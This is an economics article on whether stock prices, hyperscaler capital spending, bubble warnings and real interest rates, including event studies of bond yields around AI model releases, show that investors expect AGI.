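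The optimists and sceptics in Goldman's report were mostly arguing about how valuable an ordinary technology would be. Even Briggs was not forecasting AGI. He called the larger gains that some studies expect from superintelligence possible, but thought it premature to assume them. Acemoglu thought superintelligence unlikely within thirty years.

### Covello two years later

In May 2026 Covello reviewed his predictions on the Goldman Sachs podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026). He had underestimated how many consumers would use AI, and he called the technology's progress "incredible". He had also expected hyperscalers to cut capex if their shares lagged the market, but the shares lagged and the companies raised capex.

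Covello had largely dropped his doubts about capability. In Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), he wrote that businesses were held back by badly organised data and the cost of using expensive models for simple work, and no longer by the models themselves. That brought him closer to Cahn, whose doubts had always been mainly about returns.

Covello was at least as sceptical about returns as before. Chipmakers normally prosper when their customers do, but in this boom they were making record profits while most of the companies that bought or rented their chips lost money on AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'At some point you've got to make money'*, supported him with MIT research in which 95% of organisations reported no return on their AI pilots. But pilots are early trials, so this is weak evidence about what companies will earn once they have reorganised their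 work around AI.

George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, replied that the AI developers had reached in about three years a level of revenue that took cloud companies at least 15. He thought large companies were slow because they had to fit AI into old systems, and that start-ups designed around it were already far more productive. The host, Allison Nathan, pointed out that in 2024 Covello had given AI up to two years to prove itself, and that he was now giving it another two.

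Lee agreed that the sums were daunting. He expected total spending of $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and thought AI would have to create new economic activity to earn that back, because taking profits from existing industries would not be enough. This argument comes closer than Covello's to making the investment depend on transformative AI, but Lee's precedents included the computer revolution, and investors could expect something similar without believing in AGI.

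### Why the hyperscalers keep spending

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In spring 2026, forecasts for the year came to $755 billion, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Plans had grown by October, when Fortune reported that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Goldman Sachs estimated global AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion, which includes private companies and the rest of the world but excludes spending unrelated to AI.

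The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had made free cash flow negative at both Alphabet and Meta, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated. Managers who spend this much presumably expect large gains from AI or large losses without it.

Cahn stressed the second motive in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He argued that if only one AI company existed, it would build slowly and learn from each data centre before starting the next, even if it knew AI would be as important as the internet. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build fast because they are defending their positions in a cloud market then worth about $250 billion a year. When one expands, the others have to follow or risk losing customers, land and power supplies, so overbuilding can be rational. Cahn added that strong believers in AI might even want to build less, since rapid progress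 would make today's data centres obsolete sooner.

Defensive motives alone can justify large spending. Suppose a cloud company earns $20 billion a year and expects to lose half of it permanently unless it builds AI data centres. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of that loss is $10 billion / 0.10, or $100 billion. The company could sensibly spend up to that amount even if AI brought in no new profit.

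Wachter and Wachter take the capex as evidence of high expectations. They assume that managers keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the five companies owned about $620 billion of AI capital before the boom and lost a quarter of it each year to wear and obsolescence. The companies have spent or are projected to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, enough to replace what wears out and increase that capital to about $1.67 trillion. The ideal amount of capital in the model rises in proportion to productivity, so managers must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

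AI started at only about 3% of the economy, so this adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. The top of Wachter and Wachter's range, 58%, requires two more productivity leaps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, and cannot be derived from capex alone. They gave each leap a 50% chance because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty. They supported that choice partly with published forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so citing the 58% as evidence that the hyperscalers expect AGI would be circular.

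The lower figure is more informative, and is close to the 6.1% over ten years that Briggs expected without AGI. But it relies on an estimate of $1.09 trillion in capex for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If spending stayed at $755 billion, the implied productivity gain would be 2.4-fold.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each company may be investing as if it will win a market that not all of them can win. To test the second possibility, they redid the calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This calculation still assumes that the reward is new AI output, so it does not capture spending meant to protect existing profits. In their slides, they write that either the spending is "the largest misallocation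 of capital in history" or a productivity boom is coming.

The hyperscalers are unlikely to be spending only to defend their existing businesses. They now spend about three times as much each year as the entire cloud market was worth when Cahn described it. Even if they are also protecting search and advertising, their managers probably expect AI to bring in large new revenues. But the amount they spend doesn't show that they expect AI to do most paid mental work.

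### What a bubble warning reveals

Someone who calls AI a bubble is claiming that the market is wrong. The warning is evidence of what that person believes and what they think other investors believe, but those investors may be buying for different reasons.

Torsten Slok, the chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, has pointed out that the hyperscalers predict their free cash flow will surge in 2028. Fernholz (2026), in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, explained that this is when they expect their chips to pay off. If the surge does not come, investors who counted on it will have overpaid. This could happen because AI stops improving, customers are slow to adopt it or competition keeps prices low, and only the first of these has much to do with AGI.

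Most of the warnings are about profit. Covello and Lee discussed the economics of AI at length in May 2026 without bringing up AGI. Cahn mentioned AGI in June 2024, when he warned that the AI bubble was "reaching a tipping point", but his figures were about revenue. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than quadrupled since then.

A sceptic's investment advice can also suggest the opposite of what he believes. In 2024 Covello told investors to keep their shares in chipmakers, utilities and hyperscalers, because the spending would continue and bubbles can take a long time to burst. A portfolio built on that advice would have looked like an AI enthusiast's. By 2026 he preferred hyperscalers to chipmakers. He thought the hyperscalers' shares would do better if their customers began to profit from AI, or if the companies cut some of their spending and their cash flow recovered. An investor who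 buys Alphabet on this reasoning may be betting that the AI boom will slow down.

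## How bonds and shares react to AI progress

Share prices and bubble warnings mostly concern how large profits will be and who will keep them. A government bond pays the same sum whichever company wins the AI race, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value future money compared with money today. AGI should change that for everyone, including people who own no AI shares, so economists use bonds to check what share prices seem to imply.

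The best bonds for this purpose are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. The US government raises the payments on them in line with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either great wealth or extinction. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to go without things now, and someone who fears extinction also saves less. Borrowers must then offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. Real interest rates are easier to interpret than share prices because both prospects should push them up.

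A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + x + γg − ½γ²σ²

- r is the yearly real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people mark down the future simply because it is later.
- x is the yearly probability of human extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.
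- σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the other terms are negligible, the real rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses growth of 30% a year as its benchmark for beneficial transformative AI. Without extinction risk, that growth would raise the real rate to 31%. The last term accounts for precautionary saving by people who are unsure of their future income. With γ at 1, it lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points if σ is 2%, but would lower it by two points if σ were 20%.

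Actual rates were far below those levels. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who bet on higher rates could profit.

They supported the link with growth using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or more. Their evidence on extinction is thinner, as they had to rely on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi which found that people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

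The argument also has exceptions, which Chow and colleagues acknowledged in November 2023. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that raises everyone's consumption gives them no reason to save less. They also have no reason to save less if AI keeps producing new goods that keep extra money as valuable as before. The June 2026 version keeps the central argument and discusses such exceptions in an appendix, according to Andrews and Farboodi.

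Halperin's recent claims are narrower than the 2023 conclusion. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he said investors did not seem to expect growth of 30% a year within five, ten or perhaps even twenty years. He said growth of 5% would still be astounding but would be hard to detect in interest rates.

### What today's rates can rule out

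Real rates have risen substantially since 2022. The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026, and investors had not seen 3% in 25 years (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). In early December the 10-year real yield was also 2.95% (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

An example shows how strongly investors could believe in AGI even with a yield of this size. Suppose a bond will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. As before, ρ is 1% and γ is 1. The economy will grow at either 2% or 10% a year for the whole period, and investors don't know which. They would pay $40.66 for the bond if they were sure of slow growth and only $3.69 if they were sure of fast growth. An investor who gives fast growth a 20% chance will pay 0.8 × 40.66 + 0.2 × 3.69, or $33.26.

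| Chance of 10% growth | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $33.26 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $22.17 | 5.0% |
| 80% | $11.08 | 7.3% |
| 100% | $3.69 | 11.0% |

A 20% chance of 10% growth raises the yield by only 0.7 points. Most of the bond's price comes from the slow-growth case, where the bond is worth much more. Even if growth in the fast case were infinite, the bond would still be worth 80% of $40.66, and its yield would be just over 3.7%. A 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years has the same effect.

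Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect AGI to transform the economy soon, but investors could still think it has a 10% or 20% chance of doing so.

The rise in rates since 2022 is also hard to interpret, because much of it came too early to be explained by a growing belief in the fast path alone. The 10-year real yield rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% by the end of the year. That was about two-thirds of its total rise since March 2022, and most of it came before the release of ChatGPT. Halperin thinks the main cause was probably central banks' fight against inflation, with some contribution from companies borrowing to build data centres. If belief in the fast path were the only cause, the increase in the 30-year yield from 1.6% to 2.95% would imply that investors had gone from giving it no chance to giving it about a 37% chance.

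Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked for other causes. They studied the natural rate, which is the short-term real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about a percentage point since its low in 2020 or 2021. Its movements around 52 news items about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 AI model releases, and it also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. That left most of the rise unexplained, and they suggested looking at global changes such as rising barriers to trade and investment.

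### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi used an event study, which here measures how yields change when investors learn something about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields typically began falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

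Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. They used the median forecast of when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a long Turing test and tests of robotic skill. This forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases, while the changes around the other 13 were too small to distinguish from chance.

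To test whether the falls could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases, and measured how yields moved around those dates. They also kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the real one, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

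| Test and period around each release | All releases | Releases that brought the AGI forecast forward |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Random dates, 30 trading days either side | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields, 15 trading days either side | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Shifted yields, 30 trading days either side | 15.0% | 12.0% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5%. The evidence is therefore fairly good that yields fall over the shorter period, but weaker that they stay down for six weeks. A further test compared the size of each change in yields with the size of the change in the Metaculus forecast. The two were clearly related over the shorter period (0.3%) but not over the longer one (44%).

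Long periods also include unrelated news. The releases of GPT-4 and Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, for example, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date changed the results little, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates made the results statistically insignificant. Christensen and Rudebusch used only three days around each release and still found that yields fell, so other news is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

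Share prices showed no comparable pattern. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's stock moved clearly around the releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories.

### Disappointment or good news?

By the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors now expect less growth or worry less about extinction. In September 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract of an earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi on his blog and answered the question in its title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". A year later Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed".

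Andrews and Farboodi now conclude almost the opposite, that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence is that news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with it. They leave open what investors expect transformative AI to do.

Disappointment is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus results, since yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster. If γ is 2, it would also mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and all 30 together by nearly 1.5 points. Few investors can have concluded from three years of AI progress that most of the economy's normal growth would disappear.

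Relief about extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative prices. But around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

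Yields could also fall because investors are more optimistic about AI. One explanation is that the gains would be shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In that model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. If this model is right, low rates do not count against AGI. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand.

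Wealthy people also tend to save a larger share of their money, so an AI boom that enriches them could increase the supply of savings and lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Ricardo Caballero of MIT for this effect. This explanation does not fit as well with a fall in rates in the weeks around a release, because in Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism first raises real rates while companies build, and rates are lower only once the new capital is in place.

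Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could also make government debt safer, because faster growth brings in much more tax but adds little to government spending over the next decade. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. In the earlier set of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over fifteen days. On those figures, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 points more annual growth after each release to explain the fall, or 0.2 points after all 17. An increase that small would reflect good news about an ordinary technology, far short of AGI.

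This explanation has weaknesses too. If investors thought the government was less likely to default, insurance against default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Still, the bond manager PIMCO has written that AI may lower rates in the medium term through precautionary saving and healthier government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run.

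All these explanations assume that yields fall when AI advances, but whether they do may depend on which models researchers count. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 models, including 23 with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero.

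Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to make more companies borrow to use them. Either would mean that investors care about who controls AI as well as how capable it is. But the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend in yields, and the difference may be due to chance, given the small sample. He also did not find that yields responded differently when Metaculus forecasters predicted that AGI would arrive sooner. Andrews and Farboodi rely most on finding such a response.

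### When Jensen Huang declared AGI

The share moves after Huang's September announcement about Astra look like a more direct test. Nvidia fell 2% that day, while CoreWeave rose 15% and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank rose 2%. When Huang declared AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%.

Price moves on a single day prove little. Prices respond only to what investors did not already know, and by Roytburg's count, Huang had already declared AGI twice before September. Astra was new, and the analyst Gil Luria said it put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. That lead would help OpenAI's partners whether or not Astra was AGI. Months of worry about CoreWeave's debt had also pushed down its shares, so they had more room to recover. A 2% fall is small compared with the swings in Nvidia's shares later in the year.

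Roytburg noted that Astra had little effect on real interest rates either, but one day of small moves in the bond market is no more informative. In the 30-year example, if investors raised their estimate of the chance of 10% growth from 10% to 11%, the yield would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the two-year Treasury yield rose 0.17 percentage points in one week around the start of December.
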